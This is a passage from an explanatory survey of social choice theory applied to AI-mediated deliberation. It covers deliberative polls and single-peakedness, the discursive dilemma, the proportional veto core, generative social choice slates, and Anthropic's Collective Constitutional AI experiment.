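Public acceptance is also uncertain, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. Participants in DeepMind's experiments were paid volunteers, and no policy depended on the statement they chose. People with something at stake might rank the statements falsely or slant the written opinions used to simulate ballots. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, false rankings must sometimes benefit the person who submits them. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes honest input and that regular users might learn to manipulate it. They also leave open who should train and run it.

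## Whether deliberation makes a coherent collective will possible

The Habermas Machine works on opinions that people write alone. Many political theorists think a popular will depends on people talking to each other, because discussion can change preferences before anyone counts them. In 1986 the philosopher Jon Elster described the most ambitious version of this idea, in which rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous, leaving nothing to aggregate. Hardly anyone expects that of a large public. A more modest version is that people who still disagree about what to do can come to agree on what the dispute is about, and that this is enough to prevent a Condorcet cycle. Miller (1992) made an early case for this version in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, arguing that discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences.

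### How talk could remove a cycle

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must choose a coal, gas or wind plant for their town (an example adapted from List, Luskin and colleagues, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, 2013). Ann ranks them coal, gas, wind. Ben ranks them gas, wind, coal, and Cara ranks them wind, coal, gas. Majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind and wind to coal, which forms a cycle. The three then talk and learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between on both counts. Cara, who cares most about clean air, now ranks gas second, ahead of coal. All three still have different favourites, but gas now beats each of the other plants by two votes to one.

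Black's median voter theorem explains why this works for any odd number of voters and any number of options on a line. When voters are ordered by their favourites, the median voter is the one in the middle. That voter prefers their own favourite to any option on its left. So does everyone whose favourite is the same or further right, because the option on the left is further from what they want. Together these people are a majority, and the same reasoning covers options on the right. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies the theorem to ranking AI models on several tests, proves that majority rule then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

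Single-peaked preferences also remove the incentive to lie. A voter whose favourite is left of the median can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which moves the winner further away.

John Dryzek and the philosopher Christian List gave the argument its best-known form in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). They held that the impossibility theorems leave room for meaningful democratic decisions under certain conditions, and that deliberation can promote those conditions. People who deliberate have to give reasons that others could accept, and this helps them to identify what is at stake. List calls the result meta-agreement, meaning agreement on how to think about a choice, as opposed to agreement on what to choose. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, set out the process in three steps:

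1. Discussion leads people to see the decision in terms of one shared issue, such as the trade-off between cost and clean air.
2. They agree on where each option lies on that line.
3. Each person's preferences become single-peaked along that line.

### What deliberative polls found

List and colleagues ran the first empirical test of this argument, using deliberative polls, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin introduced. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and send the participants balanced briefing papers. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issue in small moderated groups and questioning competing experts, then answer the original questions again. The researchers used nine polls of between 132 and 343 people each. The polls covered thirteen issues and asked participants to rank three to five options on each. Nine of the issues concerned electricity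 supply in Texas. The others were the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and tax sharing around New Haven, Connecticut.

In any large sample, some people's rankings will break the pattern, so the researchers measured how close each sample came to it. Their score, S, is the largest share of people whose rankings are single-peaked on the same line:

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of people and *m* is the number whose rankings fit the best line. In the cycle above, a line with gas in the middle fits Ann's and Ben's rankings but not Cara's, so S is two thirds. If nobody ranks two options equally, S is at least two thirds with three options, one third with four, and two fifteenths with five.

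Across the thirteen issues, the average S rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Most of the gain came on issues that had received little public attention and among people who did well on a factual quiz at the end of the weekend.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average S before | Average change | Change among high scorers | Change among low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
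| Moderate | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

The quiz results cover only ten of the issues, including four of the seven in the top row. The high-attention issues had three options each, which raises their starting scores, but the pattern of changes remained after a rough correction for this. The biggest gain, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on tax sharing, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. In that poll, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first. In both halves, most or all of the gain on taxes came around the time they discussed taxes, so that discussion probably caused it.

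An index of agreement on participants' first choices rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. This supports the claim that people can come to share a view of the dispute without settling it.

List and colleagues point out that Riker had allowed for this possibility. He wrote that a common view of the political dimension would guarantee a consistent majority ranking, but he expected such a view only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without being in the news. That is fair, though it means the method has worked best where opinion was least settled.

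The polls also had no cycles to remove. Every sample had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend. The evidence that a higher S prevents cycles comes from other sources, including a simulation of a million random sets of rankings, in which Condorcet winners were more common when S was higher. Even after the weekend, the best line did not fit the rankings of about four people in ten on average.

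Discussion changed which option won on eight of the thirteen issues. The Australian sample first favoured a republic with a directly elected president, but after discussion it favoured one whose parliament appoints the president. Direct election remained the Condorcet winner among people who had been interviewed but did not attend, and in a separate national survey. The participants and the wider public therefore each had a coherent majority view, but the views differed. Revel and Pénigaud describe the product of a deliberative poll as a hypothetical will, what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. That leaves open whether an official who has to carry out the popular will should follow this hypothetical will or the public's present opinion.

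Later research has relied heavily on simulation, with mixed results. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) modelled people who hear each other's rankings and adjust their own. When the simulated people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) repeated the simulation. No cycles remained when people gave their own opinion a weight below about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups that started without a cycle could end up with one when the weight was between 0.73 and 0.85, but only under one of three ways of measuring the distance between rankings.

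Sahrani also built a model in which people discuss where the candidates stand as well as their own views. The simulated groups quickly moved towards single-peaked preferences, but this is weak support for the theory because the model predicted real people's opinions poorly. In data from America in One Room, a large deliberative poll, participants' initial opinions predicted their final opinions better than the model did.

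Some theorists give discussion a smaller role. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) models a process in which random small groups each discuss one pair of options, and a voting rule then combines their conclusions by counting head-to-head wins. Discussion improves the inputs to the voting rule, but somebody still has to choose the rule.

### Who draws the line

Agreeing on the issue does not guarantee single-peaked preferences. Jonathan Aldred made this objection in a comment on Dryzek and List, *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004). As Ottonelli and Porello retell it, some qualities, such as hair colour, have no natural order, and a person can like very short and very long hair but dislike anything in between. Similarly, someone might want a city to build a whole railway or none of it, because half a railway is useless. Ottonelli and Porello reply that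 such a person is judging by something else, such as usefulness, but that confirms that the group does not yet order the options along the same line.

They then argue that meta-agreement demands much more than it seems. If everyone judged the options by fairness alone, everyone would rank them the same way. To disagree along a single line, people need two values that put the options in exactly opposite orders, as fairness and productivity might. But one plan can be both fairer and more productive than another, and then the two values do not form a single line. People must also mean the same thing by "fair" and agree on what each policy would do, which is often what they are arguing about. Complete agreement on a ranking can be easier to reach. For example, feminists and liberals with different ideas of equality have supported the same gender quotas.

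This criticism weakens the explanation more than it weakens the polling results. S measures how people's rankings fit together, but not why they do. List and colleagues infer shared understanding from the larger gains among well-informed participants, which is reasonable but indirect evidence. People can also produce single-peaked rankings by copying politicians they trust.

A second dimension to an issue can bring cycles back, as one would expect from McKelvey's theorem. If Cara also cares about jobs at the local coal mine, she has good reason to rank coal above gas, and the original cycle returns. More discussion might make her surer of that ranking. When two of the Texas polls asked people to rank five broad goals, such as low costs, a clean environment and few power cuts, the best line fitted only about a third of participants, even after the weekend.

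The choice of line can also decide the winner. If any one of Ann, Ben and Cara swaps their second and third choices, the cycle disappears, but a different plant wins in each case.

| Plant in the middle of the line | Who changes | New ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Cara | wind, gas, coal | Gas |
| Coal | Ben | gas, coal, wind | Coal |
| Wind | Ann | coal, wind, gas | Wind |

Nobody's first choice changes in any of these cases. A briefing that compares the plants on cost and pollution puts gas in the middle, while one that compares them on local jobs or speed of construction might put coal or wind there. The person who writes the briefing then has the same power as a chair who sets the order of votes. This power is harder to detect, because the final rankings are coherent and the winner beats every rival.

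Something similar happened in Australia. Before the weekend, the line that fitted most people's rankings had direct election in the middle, and afterwards it had appointment by parliament there. The middle option won both times. Participants may have learned how the two systems would work, so this is not evidence that the organisers steered the result. But nobody can tell learning from steering by the rankings alone. Organisers of deliberative polls also fix the options in advance. For a poll on democratic reform, Fishkin and his colleagues had a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals, according to Democracy's *Can We Deliberate Please*. A balanced panel guards against party bias, but the public did not choose the panel.

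### When the majority contradicts itself

So far the group has only had to rank options. A group statement usually makes several connected claims, and majority votes on those claims can contradict each other even when every member's views are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara consider whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote.

| | 16-year-olds understand politics well enough | If they do, they should have the vote | They should have the vote |
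|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for lowering the voting age but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. 16-year-olds therefore get the vote if the group votes on the reasons and then draws the conclusion, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers groups that must judge at least two basic claims and a third that links them, as in the table. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

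- It works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgements.
- It gives every person's judgements the same weight.
- It decides each claim only by who accepts that claim, and applies the same standard to every claim.
- Its results are always complete and consistent. The group accepts each claim or its denial, and never contradicts itself.

The table is enough to prove this for three people. Exactly two of them accept that 16-year-olds understand politics, two accept that 16-year-olds should have the vote if they understand politics, and two accept that they should not have the vote. A rule that treats all people alike and all claims alike must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them all produces the contradiction in the bottom row. Rejecting them all is also contradictory, because it means saying that 16-year-olds should have the vote while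 denying that they should have it if they understand politics.

The Habermas Machine avoids this problem because its members vote on whole texts, and a competent language model can usually keep a text consistent. In the theorem's terms, it no longer decides each claim separately. But the winning text can include claims that most members reject. In this example, any consistent text that takes a position on all three points must contradict a majority on at least one of them. The text can also leave a point out, for instance by praising young people's knowledge of politics and saying nothing about whether they should vote. A system that rewards agreement may well favour such omissions. If members can challenge a text clause by clause, as Zaghouani proposes, and a majority settles each challenge, the majority's decisions can again be inconsistent with one another.

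### What carries over to a machine that mediates in private

Most of the reasons to expect meta-agreement depend on people answering each other. In Dryzek's view, quoted by Ottonelli and Porello, having to defend preferences in public eliminates those that people cannot defend. Someone who types an opinion to a machine for five minutes faces no such pressure. They also have no experts to question and no weekend to spend learning, and learning was associated with the largest gains in the deliberative polls. Revel and Pénigaud find that few of the computational tools they review ask participants for more than minimal reflection on their positions.

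Private mediation could still have some effect. List and colleagues allow that people might arrive at the same view of an issue by thinking alone, although they did not test this. A good group statement could also help, much as a discussion does, by setting out the trade-off that divides the group. The statement does seem to have brought people together in DeepMind's experiments, which would give the machine a role like that of the person who writes the briefing. If a language model describes a dispute over power plants as a trade-off between cost and pollution, its description already places gas in the middle of the options.

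Honesty may also be harder to secure. Sahrani proves that people can gain by misreporting their preferences in Rad and Roy's model of discussion, but adds that in real life a person may argue less convincingly for a view they do not hold. This deterrent to misreporting is weaker when nobody can question people about what they write.

Deliberative polls made people's preferences more structured without increasing agreement. The Habermas Machine increased agreement, but nobody measured its effect on structure. That would require rankings of at least three options, and DeepMind asked participants only how far they agreed with one position at a time. A direct test would have people rank several policies before and after a session, with some groups talking face to face and others writing to the machine.

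## Choosing statements so that minorities are guaranteed a say

Even after a group has talked things over, some rule has to turn its members' views into a text. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, under which a united majority always gets its way. Two overlapping teams of researchers have kept the language model but replaced majority choice with methods that are proven to guarantee minorities a say. Chooi and colleagues still choose a single statement, but they let every coalition of voters block statements in proportion to its size. The other approach, generative social choice, produces a slate (a short list of statements) that represents different parts of the public according to their numbers.

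### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the idea behind the veto method in 1981. In the example that Chooi and colleagues give, a coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all rank 70% of the options above it. A larger coalition needs to agree on fewer options, so one with 60% of the voters needs only 40%. (Strictly, the share must be slightly more than these figures.) In general, a coalition *T* blocks a statement if all its members prefer every option in some set *S* to it, and

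$$\text{share of options in } S > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

Here |*T*| is the number of people in the coalition and *n* is the number of voters. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no coalition can block.

In the seven-voter election, four voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*; two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*; and one ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. The three voters who put *a* last are 43% of the electorate, so they can block *a* if they all prefer more than 57% of the options to it. They all prefer *b* and *c*, which are 67% of the options, so *a* drops out even though it is the Condorcet winner. The four voters who put *c* last block it in the same way. Nobody can block *b*, so it is alone in the core. The veto core thus selects the Borda winner over the Condorcet winner in this case, and a defender of majority rule could reasonably object.

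With a finite list of statements, there is always at least one that no coalition can block. Suppose ten voters face eleven statements, and each voter in turn strikes out the remaining statement they like least, which leaves one. To block it, three of the voters would all have to prefer more than 70% of the statements to it. But each of them struck out a statement they liked less than the survivor. Excluding those three statements and the survivor itself leaves at most seven of the eleven, or 64%, that all three could prefer. The same counting works for coalitions of any size, so the guarantee covers every possible coalition, whereas group-aware consensus, a score that some online platforms use, protects only the clusters of voters that the software finds.

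### An endless supply of statements

A language model can write any number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues replace the share of options with a probability. They treat the model as a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible statement, and measure a set of statements by the chance that the next one the model writes is in the set.

In the paper's example of 99 neutral statements and one insulting one, the Schulze method lets a slight majority choose the insult. Suppose that 51 of 100 voters prefer the insult, and that the model writes it 1% of the time and a neutral summary 99% of the time. Under the veto core, any two of the other 49 voters can block the insult. Two voters can block a statement if they both prefer more than 98% of the model's drafts to it, and these two prefer the neutral drafts, which make up 99%. To block a neutral summary, the 51 would need to prefer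 more than 49% of the drafts to it, but they prefer only the insult, which makes up 1%.

With infinitely many possible statements, the core can be empty. For example, if everyone always agrees that some other draft would be slightly better, the whole electorate blocks every statement. Chooi and colleagues therefore add a small allowance, ε (epsilon), to the share a coalition needs to block a statement. Some statements then always survive, and a random draft is one of them with probability at least ε. A statement's critical ε is the smallest allowance that protects it from every coalition. Statements with a critical ε closer to zero are better common ground.

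The method for finding a surviving statement is simple:

1. Draw a large number of drafts from the model.
2. Pick a voter at random, ask which of the remaining drafts they like least, and delete it.
3. Repeat the second step until one draft is left.

The number of drafts needed grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving ε requires about four times as many. The number does not depend on the size of the population. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no other method can work with substantially fewer drafts in the worst case.

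In that worst case, their formula requires about 10,800 drafts for 95% confidence in a result within an allowance of 0.1, and the first voters would have to name the worst of several thousand texts. Comparing two texts at a time is easier, but finding one person's least favourite among 1,000 drafts takes 999 comparisons. In practice, a model would have to predict most of the voters' answers, as the reward model does in the Habermas Machine, and the guarantee would then depend on how accurate those predictions were.

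Producing an acceptable statement takes far fewer drafts than identifying one. With the same allowance, 30 drafts have a 95% chance of including at least one acceptable statement, and the Habermas Machine's batch of 16 has at least an 81% chance. A better way of choosing from the pool may therefore matter more than a larger pool.

### Tests on simulated voters

To test the method, Chooi and colleagues drew 100 adults for each of six topics from a set of fictional profiles modelled on the American census. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote a statement for each person and then ranked all 100 statements as each person would. The researchers gave the voting rules only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then measured each winner's critical ε against all 100. They did this 40 times per topic.

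Veto by consumption, in which all voters wear away their least favourite remaining options at the same speed, did best. The table gives the average critical ε in percentage points, and lower is better. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes.

| Rule | Abortion | Average of the six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Borda count | 0.8 | 0.3 |
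| Schulze method | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Instant runoff | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Random choice | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Plurality rule | 8.7 | 3.4 |

The voting rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections. Plurality rule did worse than a random choice on all six topics, but the Schulze method came close to the core. On abortion, its winners fell short of satisfying every coalition by about one percentage point on average, so the tyranny of the majority was mostly a theoretical danger in these tests. However, an average can hide a few bad cases, which are where a guarantee matters most.

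The researchers also tried replacing the vote with a GPT model that wrote a common-ground statement itself. When it could see 20 voters' rankings, it did about as well as the Schulze method, but it did much worse when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, its statement had an average critical ε of 28 percentage points when it had no information about the voters, and 20 when it saw the 20 voters' rankings. A random choice scored 18 and veto by consumption 0.1. The model beat the random choice only when given full descriptions of the voters, scoring 11. It has probably learned what the general public would accept, which is little help with a group whose views differ. This is a good reason to keep the vote, although the conservatives in this test were also simulated by a language model.

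### Who chooses the distribution

The guarantee depends on how often the model writes each kind of statement. Suppose the voters' preferences stayed the same but the model produced the insult half the time instead of 1% of the time. The 51 voters who like the insult could then block the neutral summary, since 50% is more than the 49% they need, and the other 49 could no longer block the insult. In one of their proofs, Chooi and colleagues use an even simpler case, in which half the voters prefer one of two statements and half prefer the other. The only acceptable statement is then the one the model is slightly more likely to write.

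This lets someone change the result by flooding the list, which the Schulze method prevents. At the university reception with six drinks, the four theologians can block beer, and coffee is the only drink in the core. If the organiser adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka, the five business school guests prefer half of the ten drinks to coffee, which is enough to block it. The theologians also prefer half the list to beer, but four guests out of nine can block a drink only if they prefer more than 56% of the list to it. The core now contains only beer. The veto core does, however, protect voters from a bare majority, which the Schulze method does not.

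Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They point out that ordinary voting rules face the same issue, because a rule that treats all options alike in effect gives them equal weight. They suggest several sources for the distribution. One is a base model, a language model before the training that turns it into an assistant, since base models seem to be more politically moderate. Another is to pick a voter at random and have a model write from that person's point of view, as in the experiments. On the platforms Polis and Remesh, which *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) surveys alongside these methods, participants write the statements themselves, which also gives the designers less control.

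Drawing statements from the voters counts the size of a camp twice, even though it seems the fairest of these methods. If 60% of voters belong to one camp and 40% to another, each camp supplies statements in proportion to its size, and everybody prefers all of their own camp's statements to all of the other's, then the majority can block everything the minority writes. If the minority's members agree with one another, they can still block the roughly two thirds of the majority's statements that they like least. The minority can therefore influence which of the majority's statements wins, but has no chance of getting one of its own chosen.

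Another suggestion is to give more weight to statements that people like more, with each person's ratings adding up to the same total. This brings back the problem of choosing a common scale for comparing how strongly different people feel.

### Giving each part of the public its own statement

When people are deeply divided, a single text may be acceptable to all of them and still describe nobody's opinion. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues instead use a language model to write a slate of statements. The model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and it writes statements that a given number of people in a group will rate as highly as possible. The researchers prove what the method guarantees if the model does both tasks perfectly, then test how well a real model does them.

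The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. With 100 people and a slate of five statements, each statement should represent 20 people, so the method assigns 20 people to each. A group of at least 20 has a valid complaint if all its members would give some possible statement at least a certain rating, such as "excellently", but each of them rates their assigned statement lower than that. The slate meets the condition if some such assignment leaves no group with a valid complaint. So if 40 people would all rate some statement "excellently", at least 21 of them must be assigned a statement they rate that highly. For *n* people and *k* statements, the minimum group size is *n*/*k*.

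Under balanced justified representation, each person has a claim to one statement that fits their views well, which works against the blandness that critics fear from the Habermas Machine. Suppose two people share a slate of two statements. Each has a specific statement that they would rate 3 and the other would rate 0, and both people would rate each of two vaguer statements 2. A rule that adds up a person's ratings across the slate prefers the two vague statements, since 2 + 2 is more than 3 + 0. Balanced justified representation requires the two specific ones.

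To choose *k* statements for *n* people, the algorithm serves one group of *n*/*k* people at a time. For 100 people and five statements, the model first writes the statement that makes the lowest rating among its 20 strongest supporters as high as possible. The algorithm adds that statement to the slate and removes those 20 people. It then repeats the process with the remaining 80 until nobody is left.

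To see why this works, take any 20 people who would all rate some statement "excellently", and consider the first round in which one of them leaves. All 20 were present when that round began, so the model could have written their statement. If it wrote a different one, that statement's 20th-best rating must also be "excellently" or higher. The person who left was among its top 20 supporters, so neither they nor the group has a complaint.

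The proof assumes that the model can read everybody's opinions at once. If it can read only 16 of the 100 people's opinions at a time, no number of requests is enough for a guarantee. There might be one statement that all 100 people like, and a separate statement for each group of 16 that only those 16 like. The model could then return one of these narrow statements every time. Five of them satisfy at most 80 people, which leaves at least 20 with a valid complaint. Fish and colleagues consider such a fragmented public unlikely. If opinions follow even a fairly complicated pattern, the model can work from a random sample of people. The size of the sample does not depend on the population, but it grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of statements.

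### What the pilots found

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about abortion policy, and GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, produced a slate of five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible.

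The average rating was 5.31. Fifty-four people said that their statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", while only one gave a rating below "well". This is impressive, since the model had never seen these people's answers. But much of it may come from having five statements to match people to. The algorithm did only slightly better than a single request that gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five statements. The average for those statements was 5.15, with 50 people answering "exceptionally" and 28 "excellently".

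The largest group with a shared objection to the algorithm's slate had five members, who preferred a statement from the other slate that would criminalise all abortions. For the single-request slate, the largest such group had nine. Both groups were well short of the 20 people needed for a valid complaint, but the researchers could test each slate only against the other's statements, not against every possible text. The guarantee does not protect a group as small as five, because a view held by fewer than 20% of people has no claim to a place on a slate of five. Under the veto core, a coalition of any size has some power, although small ones can block only statements they rank near the very bottom.

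GPT-4o predicted people's ratings reasonably well. For 500 ratings it had not seen, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, the first opinion should take up nine tenths of the words. The algorithm looks for statements with enough supporters to justify their length, starting with the highest ratings and gradually accepting lower ones.

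The sequel also shows how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings are off by up to one level, the method can rule out only complaints in which people would gain more than two levels. If the model's statements win only 80% as many supporters as the best possible statement would, a group must be 25% larger before the guarantee covers it. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm could do much better with a model that makes such errors.

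They built a working version called PROSE with GPT-4o and tried it on patients' reviews of drugs and on residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o, not people, scored the slates from 1 to 6, with different instructions from those it used to produce them. The researchers compared PROSE with four simpler methods, and the table shows the best result from any of the four. The last two columns give the share of 100 test statements that would each have given some group a valid complaint.

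| Dataset | People | Average score, PROSE | Best simpler method | Complaints, PROSE | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, even spread of ratings | 80 | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30% |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | 80 | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23% |
| Obesity drug | 80 | 3.39 | 3.20 | 10% | 17% |
| Bowling Green | 41 | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

PROSE came first every time, though on the obesity reviews its lead over two of the methods could have been chance. By these scores, however, none of its four slates met the exact guarantee, which a single valid complaint is enough to break. The scores are also doubtful evidence, because Boehmer and colleagues report that the two sets of instructions, both meant to predict the same people's preferences, gave results that correlated only weakly. At least one of them must be a poor guide to what people think. A run for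 at most 80 people took between half an hour and an hour, most of it spent waiting for the model.

For important uses, Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that does not rely on the model's predictions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and the slate would stand only if none of those statements gave a group a valid complaint. The safeguard can catch a missing view only if somebody has written it down.

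### What this gains against Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that rank all the options. The veto core only separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, and a slate only lists statements, so neither requires a ranking based on majority preferences that might form a cycle. In the three-voter Condorcet cycle, no coalition can block any option, so the veto core contains all three. This is sensible because the voters' preferences are symmetrical.

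A small set of statements can always withstand a majority challenge, even when no single statement can. In the same cycle, any two options together are safe from a majority, because only one voter in three prefers the third option to both. Two options are not always enough, but in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, Charikar, Vetta and colleagues (2024) proved that every election, however many voters and options, contains a set of six options such that no majority prefers any outside option to all six. *A few good choices* (2025) lowers the number to five, and *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) gives a short account of the proof.

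These theorems use only rankings and protect minorities less than generative social choice does. Charikar and colleagues' formula implies that ten options can always be chosen so that fewer than 37% of voters prefer any given outside option to all ten. Under balanced justified representation, 10% of voters would be enough to raise an objection.

It can do so because it uses ratings and assumes that everyone means the same thing by "excellently". Fish and colleagues show what happens without that assumption by considering a stronger condition, under which a group has a valid complaint whenever all its members prefer some other statement to their own. Suppose six people share a slate of three statements, and they form two trios with nothing in common. At least one trio gets no more than one statement. Its members' preferences form a cycle, with the first ranking the options *a*, *c*, *b*, the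 second *b*, *a*, *c*, and the third *c*, *b*, *a*. If their one statement is *a*, the second and third members both prefer *b*, and as a third of the public they deserve a statement. But *b* leaves the first and third preferring *c*, and *c* leaves the first and second preferring *a*, so no slate satisfies everybody. Generative social choice therefore avoids the cycle partly by producing several statements and partly by comparing one person's ratings with another's, which is the extra information that Sen recommends.

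The veto core doesn't require such a comparison, but which of two options it selects can depend on the other options available. If *c* is removed from the seven-voter election, the four voters who prefer *a* can block *b*, and the winner changes from *b* to *a*, as it does under the Borda count.

Voters can also still gain by casting false ballots. Suppose two voters take turns, each striking out one of three statements. The first ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and the second *b*, *a*, *c*. If both are honest, the first strikes out *c*, the second strikes out *a*, and *b* wins. But if the first strikes out *b*, the second has to strike out *c*, and *a* wins. Egor Ianovski and Aleksei Kondratev introduced veto by consumption in *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) but left open how vulnerable the method is to manipulation.

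### When only one decision is possible

A legislature can learn from a slate what positions people hold and roughly how common they are, but it can't enact a slate that contains both a pro-choice and a pro-life statement. Boehmer and colleagues say that their work should inform decisions, not automate them.

The veto core gets closer to a decision, but several statements may survive every veto. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the survivor with the highest Borda score. This is reasonable because the vetoes have already removed the most divisive statements, but it adds a second aggregation rule, and Borda results depend on which options are listed. It also fails to break the tie in the three-voter cycle.

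*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* describes a way to write a single text fairly. The system treats the choice of each word as a collective decision and picks words at random, with probabilities that maximise the product of the members' utilities. Each group has a fair influence on these probabilities, but the resulting text can still go against a group's preferences.

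*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies another possibility, in which society only excludes the options it finds indefensible and somebody else later decides which of the rest to carry out. An official with such a list still has to choose from what remains. With a slate, the obvious choice is the position that most of its statements support, which on abortion would be the pro-choice one, with three statements out of five. Choosing this way would in effect be plurality rule, which did worse than a random choice in Chooi and colleagues' tests.

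## How Collective Constitutional AI turned public votes into rules for a chatbot

A chatbot can follow many rules at once, so its developers can use a whole list of statements from which a legislature would still have to choose. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. They then trained a language model on the rules that did best. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that they believe it was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

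Anthropic already had a suitable training method, called Constitutional AI. Developers write a constitution, a list of principles in plain language. The model being trained produces two responses to each of many prompts, and a second model, the grader, decides which response better fits a given principle. These decisions replace many of the human ratings that training would otherwise need. Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles for its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic acknowledges in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), its blog post about the experiment, that this gave developers an outsized role in selecting the chatbot's values.

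### The researchers' choices and their reasons

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform that became better known after a protest movement used it in Taiwan in 2014 and 2015. Polis shows one short statement at a time, and the participant can agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to one another. In this experiment 1,002 people submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. (Both accounts give the average as 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

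The researchers made many decisions between the first vote and the finished model, and they were unusually open about them.

| Choice | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Recruit US adults who match the population in age, gender, income and geography | This was a reasonable and manageable first step |
| Admit only people with some familiarity with generative AI | Without this filter, people in pilots were confused and wrote off-topic statements |
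| Start with 21 seed statements | Pilot participants without examples proposed rules outside the scope |
| Require 30 votes before anyone adds a statement | This reduced duplicates and nonsense |
| Cut the 1,127 submissions to 275 | The rest were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible |
| Select statements by group-aware consensus | This protects smaller groups from the majority |
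| Stop at 95 ideas | Anthropic's own constitution had 95, and a similar document would make training safer and comparison easier |
| Merge similar statements | Repetition would give some ideas extra weight arbitrarily |
| Reword statements as "Choose the response that..." | The training method uses this format |
| Train both models on the same prompts | Any difference between them would then come from the constitutions |

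Most of these reasons are practical, but several of the choices also shaped the result. The familiarity test admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently discussed generative AI and read about it. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already following AI, and it may not match them in race, which the survey company's tools could not track.

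The seed statements may also have mattered more than Huang and colleagues thought. They consider it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since later participants had many other statements to vote on. But at least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final public constitution with much the same wording, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's own constitution. As an example of overlap between the two documents, Anthropic's post quotes a public principle about human rights and protection against discrimination, which began as a seed the researchers had adapted from the company's document. Participants accepted the principle by voting for it, but the overlap does not show that they would have thought of it themselves.

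The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions alone, using criteria fixed in advance, and removed about three quarters of them. By comparison, Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers rejected somewhat under half of submissions. Paid survey participants probably write more nonsense than volunteers, which may explain part of the difference.

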